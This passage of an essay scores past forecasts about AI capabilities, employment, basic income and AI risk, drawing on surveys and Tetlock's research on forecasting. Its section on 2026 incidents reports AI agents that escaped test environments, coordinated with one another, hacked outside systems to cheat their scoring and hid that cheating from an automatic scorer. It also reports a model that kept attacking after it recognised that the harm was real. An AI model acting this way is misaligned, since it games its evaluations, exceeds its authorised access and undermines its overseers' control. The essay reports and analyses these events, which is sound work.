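| Folding laundry | 2022 | Too soon |
| Truck driving fully automatable | 2027 | Open |
| Bestselling novel | 2049 | Open |
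| Putnam competition | 2050 | Too late |
| Proving publishable theorems | 2059 | Too late |
| Choosing and proving them routinely, without human help | 2059 | Open |
| HLMI | 2061 | Open |
| Full automation of labour | 2136 | Open |

Even a perfectly calibrated group should see about half of its events arrive before the even-chance date, so a single miss in either direction doesn't count against the experts. The Putnam miss does, because they gave it only a 5 per cent chance within ten years.

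Progress in mathematics doesn't show, though, that all the distant dates are too late. In 2026, a forecast for 2050 can be proved wrong only if the event comes early, so we can't yet see which milestones will come late. Of the six milestones that the experts put furthest away, AI has clearly met one and done the hardest part of another. The other four, including Go with a human amount of practice and the bestselling novel, could still come later than forecast.

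## Warnings and reassurances about AI danger

Between 2014 and 2016, well-known people argued in public about whether AI would become dangerous. The most famous warnings came from a philosopher, a physicist and an entrepreneur, and most of the reassurances came from people who built AI systems. Hardly anyone said that human extinction, the worst outcome they discussed, would happen by now, so the fact that it hasn't settles little.

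### The warnings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field could have almost any goal. He thought nearly any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. It might also behave well while it was weak, so people might get no warning. He therefore wanted researchers to work out how to control such a machine before anyone could build one.

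Bostrom gave no date for the danger he warned of. BioEdge quotes him comparing humanity to "small children playing with a bomb", and he added that we have little idea when it will go off. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 reply by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell to one of his critics, pointed out that his book explicitly does not claim "that we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

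Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had written a shorter version of the argument, which AI Impacts reproduces. He worried that machines would become very good at making decisions, whether or not they were conscious, for two reasons. First, the objective people give a machine may not match what they value. Second, a sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

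He added a point about optimisation. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of some resource between $x$, which its objective counts, and $y$, which people also care about but nobody wrote into the objective. It solves

$$\max f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+y=100.$$

If $f$ always rises with $x$, the solution is $x=100$ and $y=0$, even if the last unit of $x$ is nearly worthless and people badly need the first unit of $y$. A weak machine may never get close to this solution, so the problem gets worse as machines improve.

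In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself faster than people could evolve (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). He gave no date. In the same article Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, expected full AI within a few decades but thought people would stay in charge of it for "a decently long time".

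Only Elon Musk named a deadline. In November 2014 he wrote in a comment on Edge.org, "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," and added, "10 years at most." He said he did not mean narrow AI, which does only one kind of task. He also said leading companies hoped to prevent bad "digital superintelligences" from "escaping into the Internet". The comment soon disappeared from the site, but Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* preserved it. The article's headline announced killer robots within five years, although Musk did not mention robots in the comment.

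### The reassurances

Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but he saw no productive way to work on them yet. He also saw no path from the software of 2015 to software that would "turn evil".

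Ng concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of that amount. He also said that most people he talked to didn't think AI was on the path to consciousness, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on AI becoming conscious.

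In September 2016 a Stanford panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of a planned century-long study of AI. According to GeekWire, the panel saw no cause for immediate concern. It wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. The panel included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, so its report isn't independent of their other reassurances.

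Etzioni also ran a poll that year. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat.

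Dafoe and Russell replied that the poll was about timing, not danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They also cited Bostrom's own survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. They added that Etzioni's reasoning would also allow people to ignore the worst risks of climate change.

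The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested, and much of their dispute was about when to start preparing. Etzioni told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over a period of 50 or 100 years or more. Dafoe and Russell recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This single example doesn't show how often experts make such mistakes.

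### What AI researchers thought in 2016

The 2016 expert survey asked about harm as well as dates. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent between five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20 per cent for extremely good, 25 per cent for good, 20 per cent for neutral, 10 per cent for bad and 5 per cent for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". (Medians of separate answers don't have to add up to 100.)

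They also showed respondents Russell's argument and asked two questions about it:

| Is it an important problem? | | How valuable is work on it now, compared with other AI problems? | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less | 22% |
| Not important | 19% | Less | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More | 7% |
| Among the most important | 5% | Much more | 1.4% |

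AI Impacts, which helped to run the survey, saw "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. That is a fair description of support for the premises, since the typical respondent agreed with Russell that there was a problem. But it overstates support for the conclusions, because the typical respondent also agreed with Ng that the problem could wait. Sixty-three per cent thought that working on it then was less valuable than other AI research.

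Even so, 48 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and about 12 per cent wanted a lower one. The question's broad definition of safety research included work on making AI systems easier to understand, so respondents could support it without worrying about extinction.

### Why survival so far is weak evidence

A 5 per cent chance of disaster is hard to test even when the event can repeat. If a weather forecaster says there is a 5 per cent chance of rain on each of many days, anyone can count the wet ones. With independent trials, it takes 59 dry days in a row before a run that long would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

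$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

There is only one human history to observe, and if it ended in extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecast. Anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived, however large the risk was.

The survey's 5 per cent also depended on HLMI existing, and it doesn't exist yet. On average, the respondents gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within nine years, by 2025. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough idea of how much danger they expected from HLMI by then:

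$$0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005.$$

That is half a per cent, though the true figure could be higher if HLMI that arrived early would be more dangerous. Suppose someone in 2016 thought it equally likely that this estimate was right and that the risk was zero. After a decade without a catastrophe, they should lower the probability that the estimate was right from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.995}{0.995+1} \approx 49.9\%.$$

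Humanity's survival would be strong evidence against a forecast of even odds of extinction by 2026, but neither Bostrom nor Hawking nor the surveyed experts made one. Because survival doesn't count against their forecasts, they also deserve no credit for accuracy.

It is more useful to score smaller claims that the two sides disagreed about, such as how soon capable systems would arrive, whether they would pursue goals that their makers didn't intend, whether they would act against instructions, and whether experts and governments would come to take the risk seriously. The last of these is not direct evidence about danger, but it bears on the common dismissal that the warnings came from non-experts. The journalist who interviewed Ng for Splinter in 2015, for example, described Musk and Hawking as people who were not intimately familiar with the technology.

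### How soon capable systems arrived

By December 2026, nobody had built a superintelligence, a system much smarter than the best people in practically every field, although AI had reached some milestones in mathematics decades earlier than experts expected in 2016. Etzioni's respondents were therefore right not to expect a superintelligence within ten years. Most of them said it would take more than 25 years, which can't be confirmed until March 2041.

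Ng's technical argument has held up less well. He was right that language models learn differently from people, since today's models still need far more text than a person does. But despite this inefficiency, they now translate at least as well as an untrained bilingual person. Developers needed new ideas after 2015, including the transformer, the network design behind language models, but they reached today's systems within about a decade by building on the same deep learning that Ng was using.

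In the same interview, Ng called job losses a bigger worry than evil AI. He thought machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had. Employment figures so far do not show displacement that fast, but AI has begun to cause the kind of trouble he thought was centuries away.

### Unintended goals and broken limits

The first of Russell's premises, that a machine's objective may not match what people want, had support by the end of 2016. That December, OpenAI described a program trained to play a boat-racing game by being rewarded for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race. The mistake was easy to see and put no one in danger.

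The incidents of 2026 were more serious. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic said some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

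The fullest outside account of the OpenAI incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that about 1,200 AI agents had been communicating with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

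The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat it, rather than to steal the answers, as early reports had suggested. The agents' written reasoning showed that they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. This supports the claims that AI systems can knowingly go beyond their instructions and that they pursue unintended goals. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities, but many agents pursued a passing score by any means.

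The second premise, about resources and survival, has mixed support. Some agents joined the attack to get credentials or shared computing infrastructure, as Russell would have expected. But he had also expected a machine to protect itself in order to complete its own task, and Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also describes agents that agreed to risk failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn something useful.

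Bostrom's fear that people would get no warning has not come true so far either, because these agents misbehaved on a large scale while people could still detect and stop them. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though many tried to hide their cheating from an automatic scorer. Cotra is not reassured, because agents that did focus on deceiving people could use similar techniques and might be much harder to catch.

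The investigation has limits. It covered mainly one week of activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". But they had access to more than a thousand unredacted records, and the main findings don't depend on fine details.

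### Researchers' and governments' opinions

Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers became more supportive of safety work but not, on the whole, more pessimistic. In the 2023 version of the expert survey, about 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 48 per cent in 2016. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5 per cent. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They answered before the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

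In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio and Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After that, nobody could dismiss the worry as one held only by outsiders. Experts still disagreed, and SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that Ng considered talk of extinction vastly exaggerated.

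The US government's view has changed too. In October 2016 a White House report advised that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, and Etzioni welcomed it as a corrective to media coverage. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an agreement on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence".

The main terms of the "Super Intelligence" safety accord are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

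The accord shows that presidents now address the risk, but it is weaker evidence that the government is prepared to restrict anyone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Politicians can take a risk seriously for poor reasons, such as headlines or lobbying, so their attention is little evidence of how large the danger is.

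### Musk's ten-year limit

Musk's deadline passed in November 2024. Whether his forecast came true depends on what he meant by "something seriously dangerous", which people disagreed about from the start. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant noted that the phrase could cover anything from a stock-market crash to the end of the world. Another would have counted software that solved captchas (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) better than people do, expecting this to make anonymous communication unworkable.

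The argument that the forecast came true relies on this loose wording. By 2024 programs could solve common captchas as well as people could, although the predicted crisis did not follow. In September 2024, two months before the deadline, OpenAI reported that its model o1, given a faulty hacking exercise, had got around the fault by using a weakness in the test setup. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it showed elements of power-seeking. A defender could also say that Musk forecast a "risk", not an event, and that by 2024 many experts agreed the risk existed.

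The case against scoring Musk's prediction as met is stronger. A forecast that a risk will exist can't be proved wrong, so reading the claim that way would make it unscorable rather than met. Musk also said he didn't mean narrow AI, which rules out captcha solvers, and mentioned superintelligences escaping onto the internet. The o1 model never left its test environment. Nothing by November 2024 resembled what he described, and his limit of "10 years at most" excludes anything later.

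The Hugging Face attack came about 20 months after the deadline. The agents weren't superintelligent, but they escaped from a leading company's test environment onto the internet and attacked another company. The fairest verdict is "too soon", unless Musk meant mass deaths, in which case the forecast failed.

One of the sceptics in the LessWrong discussion made a worse prediction. He laughed at the idea that scientists could be clever enough to build such agents but "so incompetent that their experiments break out of the lab". Within twelve years, OpenAI had built such agents and failed to keep its experiments contained.

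### Ordinary engineering failures?

Sceptics' best current reply is that the incidents were ordinary engineering failures or happened only because of unusual test conditions. There is good evidence for both explanations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One reader of Cotra's post asked why nobody had simply unplugged the internet.

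The tests were also unlike normal use. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, and the models ran without the safeguards that released products have. Many of OpenAI's agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, and most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* explains that the Anthropic model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet.

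Anthropic described its models' actions as misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, did not hide what they were doing, and in some cases tried to stop. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It has an interest in that conclusion, but it also reported that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and carried on attacking.

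That experiment weakens the claim that the model was simply misled. OpenAI's case is even harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because the agents recognised that they were going beyond their tasks. Greenblatt also notes OpenAI's report that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so the behaviour wasn't confined to one badly designed test.

An engineering failure explains how the agents could get out, but not why they tried. The reply also concedes much of the original warning. Another reader of Cotra's post suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. That may well be right, but it is close to Russell's argument, which never required malice or consciousness. The danger he described could have ordinary causes, as the failure at Chernobyl did.

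Sceptics have a stronger case when they reject the idea that the incidents bring extinction close. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover. That is an impression, with no scale that others could use to measure the distance. An AI that cheats on a test would still need to take many further steps to control a company, and then a country, and people would have chances to intervene at each one.

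The strength of the engineering reply depends on whether developers can fix the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before they take effect. The company also searched recent internal tests and found no model breaking out of a properly functioning environment to reach outside systems. This is encouraging, but the system blocks escape attempts without removing a model's tendency to make them.

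According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. The sceptics' explanation will look much more plausible if a specific training mistake was responsible and correcting it stops the behaviour in more capable models too, and much less plausible if the behaviour keeps returning in new forms.

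### Verdicts

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Hawking: AI could end humanity | None | Unscorable |
| 2016 survey: 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | None | Unscorable |
| Russell: objectives may not match what people value | None | Met |
| Russell: capable machines will protect themselves and acquire resources | None | Open |
| Musk: something seriously dangerous | November 2024 | Too soon |
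| Ng: safety work of little use for hundreds of years | 2200s or later | Too late |
| Stanford panel: no machines with self-sustaining long-term goals | "Near future" | Met |
| Etzioni's respondents: no superintelligence within 10 years | March 2026 | Met |
| Most of Etzioni's respondents: more than 25 years | March 2041 | Open |
| Cotra: agents able to set up a lasting rogue operation inside an AI company | February 2027 | Open |

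The verdict on Ng assumes his Mars comparison was about when the problem would be worth working on. By 2026, AI companies had to work on it to keep their own tests under control. If he meant only that AI wouldn't develop malice or wipe people out, nothing has yet proved him wrong.

The Stanford panel's forecast was a closer call than the table suggests. In the Hugging Face incident, agents passed unfinished projects to one another, so some of the work outlasted the agents that began it. But they were still trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and their activity fell away within days as the runs ended. In late August 2026, Cotra expected agents to be capable within six months of an operation that would not end this way, so her forecast will be due for grading much sooner than most of the others.

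## Which ways of reasoning gave accurate forecasts

A forecaster can be right by luck or wrong despite good reasoning, so the verdicts alone don't show whose methods to copy. The table lists 22 forecasts from the eight cases, with the main argument behind each. It leaves out forecasts that are open or unscorable and includes no more than two from any one source.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Horizon | Verdict | Main way of reasoning |
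|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: high-risk occupations do worse | Employment | None | Met, weakly | Experts' labels, extended by a model |
| Frey and Osborne: creative and social skills resist automation | Capability | 2033 | Too late | Obstacles that engineers faced in 2013 |
| Pew's 48 per cent: machines displace more jobs than they create | Employment | 2025 | Failed | Varied |
| Pew's 52 per cent: they do not | Employment | 2025 | Met | Earlier inventions created new work |
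| Gartner: one job in three converted | Employment | 2025 | Failed | What new machines could do |
| Autor: plenty of jobs remain | Employment | None | Met so far | Remaining tasks and growing demand |
| Hinton: AI reads scans better than radiologists | Capability | 2026 | Too soon | Machines learn from more examples |
| Hinton: few new radiologists needed | Employment | 2026 | Failed | Reading scans is the job |
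| Musk: complete autonomy | Capability | 2017 | Too soon | His own company's progress |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides autonomous | Capability | 2021 | Failed | His own industry's progress |
| *Los Angeles Times* sources: driverless trucks on US roads | Capability | 2026 | Met | Prototypes, and highways being easy |
| Brooks: driverless taxis in fewer than ten US cities | Capability | 2025 | Met | Past technologies spread slowly |
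| Brooks: no free choice of pick-up point | Capability | 2032 | Too late | Past technologies spread slowly |
| Subramanian: a basic income in one or two Indian states | Policy | 2020 | Failed | Merits of the policy |
| Drèze: still a distant prospect in India | Policy | None | Met so far | Cost and politics |
| Supporters of basic income: recipients work no less | Behaviour | None | Failed | Steady income helps people find work |
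| Critics: many recipients stop working | Behaviour | None | Failed | Experiments from the 1970s |
| 2016 survey: folding laundry | Capability | 2022 | Too soon | Pooled expert judgement |
| 2016 survey: Putnam competition | Capability | 2050 | Too late | Pooled expert judgement |
| Ng: AI safety work can wait for centuries | Capability | 2200s | Too late | Limits of the software of 2015 |
| Etzioni's respondents: no superintelligence within ten years | Capability | 2026 | Met | Pooled expert judgement |
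| Musk: something seriously dangerous | Capability | 2024 | Too soon | Fast progress at leading laboratories |

Predictions about driverless services count here as capability forecasts. Predictions about basic income trials have their own label because they concern how people behave, and the verdicts used for them here are those for rich countries.

### Five features compared

The next table classifies the forecasts by five features and counts the verdicts. A forecast is missing from a comparison if the feature doesn't apply to it or its author's reasons are unclear.

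| Feature | Forecasts | Met | Too soon | Too late | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from a demonstration or new capability | Frey and Osborne (ranking), Gartner, Hinton (both), Musk (both), Zimmer, *Los Angeles Times* | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Starts from the history of adoption | Pew's 52 per cent, Autor, Brooks (both) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Starts from what machines can't yet do | Frey and Osborne (skills), Ng | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
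| Treats a job as one task | Frey and Osborne (ranking), Gartner, Hinton (jobs) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Treats a job as many tasks | Autor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allows for demand, law or cost | Autor, Brooks (both), Drèze, Subramanian, Zimmer | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Leaves them out | Frey and Osborne (ranking), Gartner, Hinton (jobs) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives a probability and a date | 2016 survey (both) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
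| Gives only a date | 15 forecasts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Gives neither | Frey and Osborne (ranking), Autor, Drèze, both sides on the trials | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pools many people's answers | Pew (both), 2016 survey (both), Etzioni's respondents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comes from one person, team or camp | 17 forecasts | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Forecasts based on how earlier technologies spread did best. Three of the four came true, against two of the eight that started from a new capability. But a gap like this can easily arise by chance in so small a sample. Of these twelve forecasts, five came true. If the starting point made no difference, the chance that at least three of the five would be among the four historical ones is

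$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{7}{1}+\binom{5}{4}\binom{7}{0}}{\binom{12}{4}}=\frac{75}{495}\approx 15\%.$$

The true chance is probably higher, because the formula treats the forecasts as independent when some are related. The same growth in American jobs made both Autor and Pew's 52 per cent right, and Brooks's two forecasts are about the same taxis.

Both forecasts based on what machines couldn't yet do predicted progress later than it came. The obstacles that Frey and Osborne and Ng described were real, but language models succeeded even though those obstacles remained.

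Only four forecasts clearly treat a job as either one task or many, which is too few to compare the two approaches. Hinton's radiology forecast is better evidence than the count, because he later identified the work he had overlooked.

Forecasters who considered demand, law or cost could still misjudge them, as Subramanian and Zimmer did. Subramanian's office had worked out what a basic income might cost before he offered his bet, and Zimmer had argued that rides would become cheap enough to replace car ownership. The research group Epoch AI reviewed methods for predicting automation and found that most score what AI could do in principle and neglect costs and incentives. Only surveys of experts gave dates, and the methods agreed very little about which jobs were most exposed.

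Undated forecasts came true more often (3 of 5) than dated ones (4 of 17), probably because without a deadline they are hard to prove wrong. The count for pooled forecasts is even less informative, because the two Pew entries are opposite answers to the same question, so one of them had to be right.

### Too soon for jobs, too late for machines?

Judging by the table, people seem to have expected job losses and new policies too soon, and new AI abilities too late. The part about jobs and policies mostly holds. Every forecast of a large change in employment or policy failed, and no forecast in the table underestimated such a change. Outside the table there are exceptions, such as the cash that governments sent out within weeks of the pandemic's start, and the accord on "Super Intelligence", which came only ten years after the White House had played the subject down.

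Of the twelve forecasts about AI capabilities, four were too late, four were too soon, one failed and three came true, so the errors did not lean in one direction. The type of task explains the errors better. AI managed jokes, essays and competition mathematics sooner than expected, and laundry and driving later. Developers can collect millions of examples of text, and a wrong answer in training costs almost nothing, while a robot has to learn from slower and more expensive attempts. Some cases don't fit this pattern. Driverless taxis came earlier than Brooks expected. Reading scans is a digital task, but it took longer than Hinton expected, and nobody has yet built a program that clearly beats people at Angry Birds.

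All four forecasts that predicted a change too soon looked ten years ahead or less, and all four that predicted it too late looked at least fourteen years ahead. This fits what the psychologist Philip Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. But some of this pattern comes from the grading date, because nobody can yet identify the long-range forecasts that were too soon.

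### Right about jobs, wrong about machines

People who were right about employment were mostly wrong about what AI would be able to do. Autor and two of Pew's sceptics, Rutledge and Glassman, expected machines to stay more limited than they have. Hinton and Mike Roberts, another Pew respondent, judged the technology fairly well but expected it to do far more damage to jobs than it has.

There were a few exceptions. In *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors expected that machines would become good at reading images and that people would still do the related work. Jari Arkko of Ericsson thought the technology would work but take a long time to deploy.

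Anyone who said jobs were safe because machines couldn't be creative was right about jobs, but that reason no longer holds, so their success in 2025 is no evidence about 2035. Autor's argument about demand is a better reason to expect jobs to last, at least while people still have some tasks left, because it doesn't depend entirely on what machines can't do.

### Single-theory and many-theory experts

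*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes a much larger sample, some 28,000 predictions that Tetlock collected from about 280 experts, including economists, political scientists and journalists. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. Events they gave a 90 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time.

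Experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their qualifications or politics. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who combined several approaches and were less sure of themselves "foxes". The hedgehogs did worse than guessing. The foxes did better and sometimes beat the rule of predicting more of the same, but formal statistical models beat everyone. Collins notes in a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that foxes were better both at matching probabilities to outcomes and at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

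Hinton fits the description of a hedgehog, because his forecast rested on one idea, that a machine would see more scans than any doctor. Brooks is harder to classify. He also applies one idea to almost everything, that technologies spread slowly, but he dates his forecasts and grades them in public every year. That idea made him more accurate than car executives, but it also led him to expect driverless taxis years later than they arrived.

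These cases can't show whether foxes forecast better, because hardly any of the forecasters were foxes. Tetlock points out that broadcasters prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup to one who explains why the status quo will probably last. A sample of famous predictions will therefore come mostly from hedgehogs.

### Training and the limits of short-range evidence

From 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments on world events. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the top 2 per cent of forecasters together all improved accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than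 an hour of training, including how to start from a base rate, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent.

*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025), a reanalysis of these findings, found that the effects of training and teams on forecasting ability shrank, disappeared or reversed after adjustment for other variables. The organisers had assigned people to training at random, which strengthens the original result, but they let forecasters choose which questions to answer, making their scores harder to compare.

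Even if training works, the tournaments provide little evidence about ten-year forecasts. Muehlhauser notes that most of their questions closed within one to six months. People often quote Tetlock's statement that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out as a general limit, but Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller fall than he had assumed. "Long-term" in Tetlock's study usually meant three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their end dates.

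*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about things that rarely change, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues argue that this undercuts two common generalisations, that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy always falls the further ahead people forecast. A national basic income, unlike AI's ability to do mathematics, resembles these slow-moving subjects, because countries rarely adopt one and the base rate is a good guide.

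### How forecasts about AI have done

For a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and to predictions that had already failed. Expertise in building AI therefore seems to help little in predicting when the field will reach a distant goal.

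Pooled forecasts of nearer and narrower events have done better. Mühlbacher and Scoblic report that the Metaculus community had an error of 0.096, on a scale similar to the Brier score, across 88 questions that asked for a number or date. Spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers would have given an error of 0.172. The community did clearly better, but an even spread is a weak baseline that even a simple trend line would usually beat.

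The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* used harder comparisons. In 2022 the institute had asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

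On AI the participants expected much too little. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

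Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these give Brier scores of about 0.58 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both much worse than a coin toss. Four related questions are a small test, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Still, the superforecasters' usual caution about change seems to have made their forecasts less accurate here.

The same people expected too much progress in climate technology. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. As in the cases from the 2010s, software advanced faster than forecast and physical equipment more slowly, so a general bias towards expecting slow or fast change can't alone explain the errors.

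The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risks, so a good short-term record also didn't show whom to believe about extinction. Specialists were more worried about AI than superforecasters were, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's view.

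### Two verdicts on futurists

Reviewers disagree about how well people have predicted technology decades ahead. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a check of non-fiction predictions that three science fiction writers had made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that 44 per cent of Isaac Asimov's predictions came true, 47 per cent of Arthur C. Clarke's and 32 per cent of Robert Heinlein's. For example, Asimov correctly wrote in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Karnofsky thinks these rates are respectable for casual guesses and that more careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously.

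The software engineer Dan Luu was much harsher. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and found that 7 per cent of Ray Kurzweil's predictions came true, 3 per cent of Michio Kaku's and 10 per cent of Patrick Dixon's. Luu objects to Karnofsky's figures because they leave out near misses and count some vague remarks as successes, including a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport.

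Counting every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong lowers the three writers' rates to 35, 40 and 28 per cent. These are still far above the rates for Luu's futurists, so most of the gap must come from stricter reading and from differences in the people and predictions reviewed. Karnofsky wanted to show that long-range forecasts about AI are worth acting on, so there is reason to be wary of his generosity. But Luu's percentages come mostly from one strict grader, and neither review has a precise measure of how hard the predictions were.

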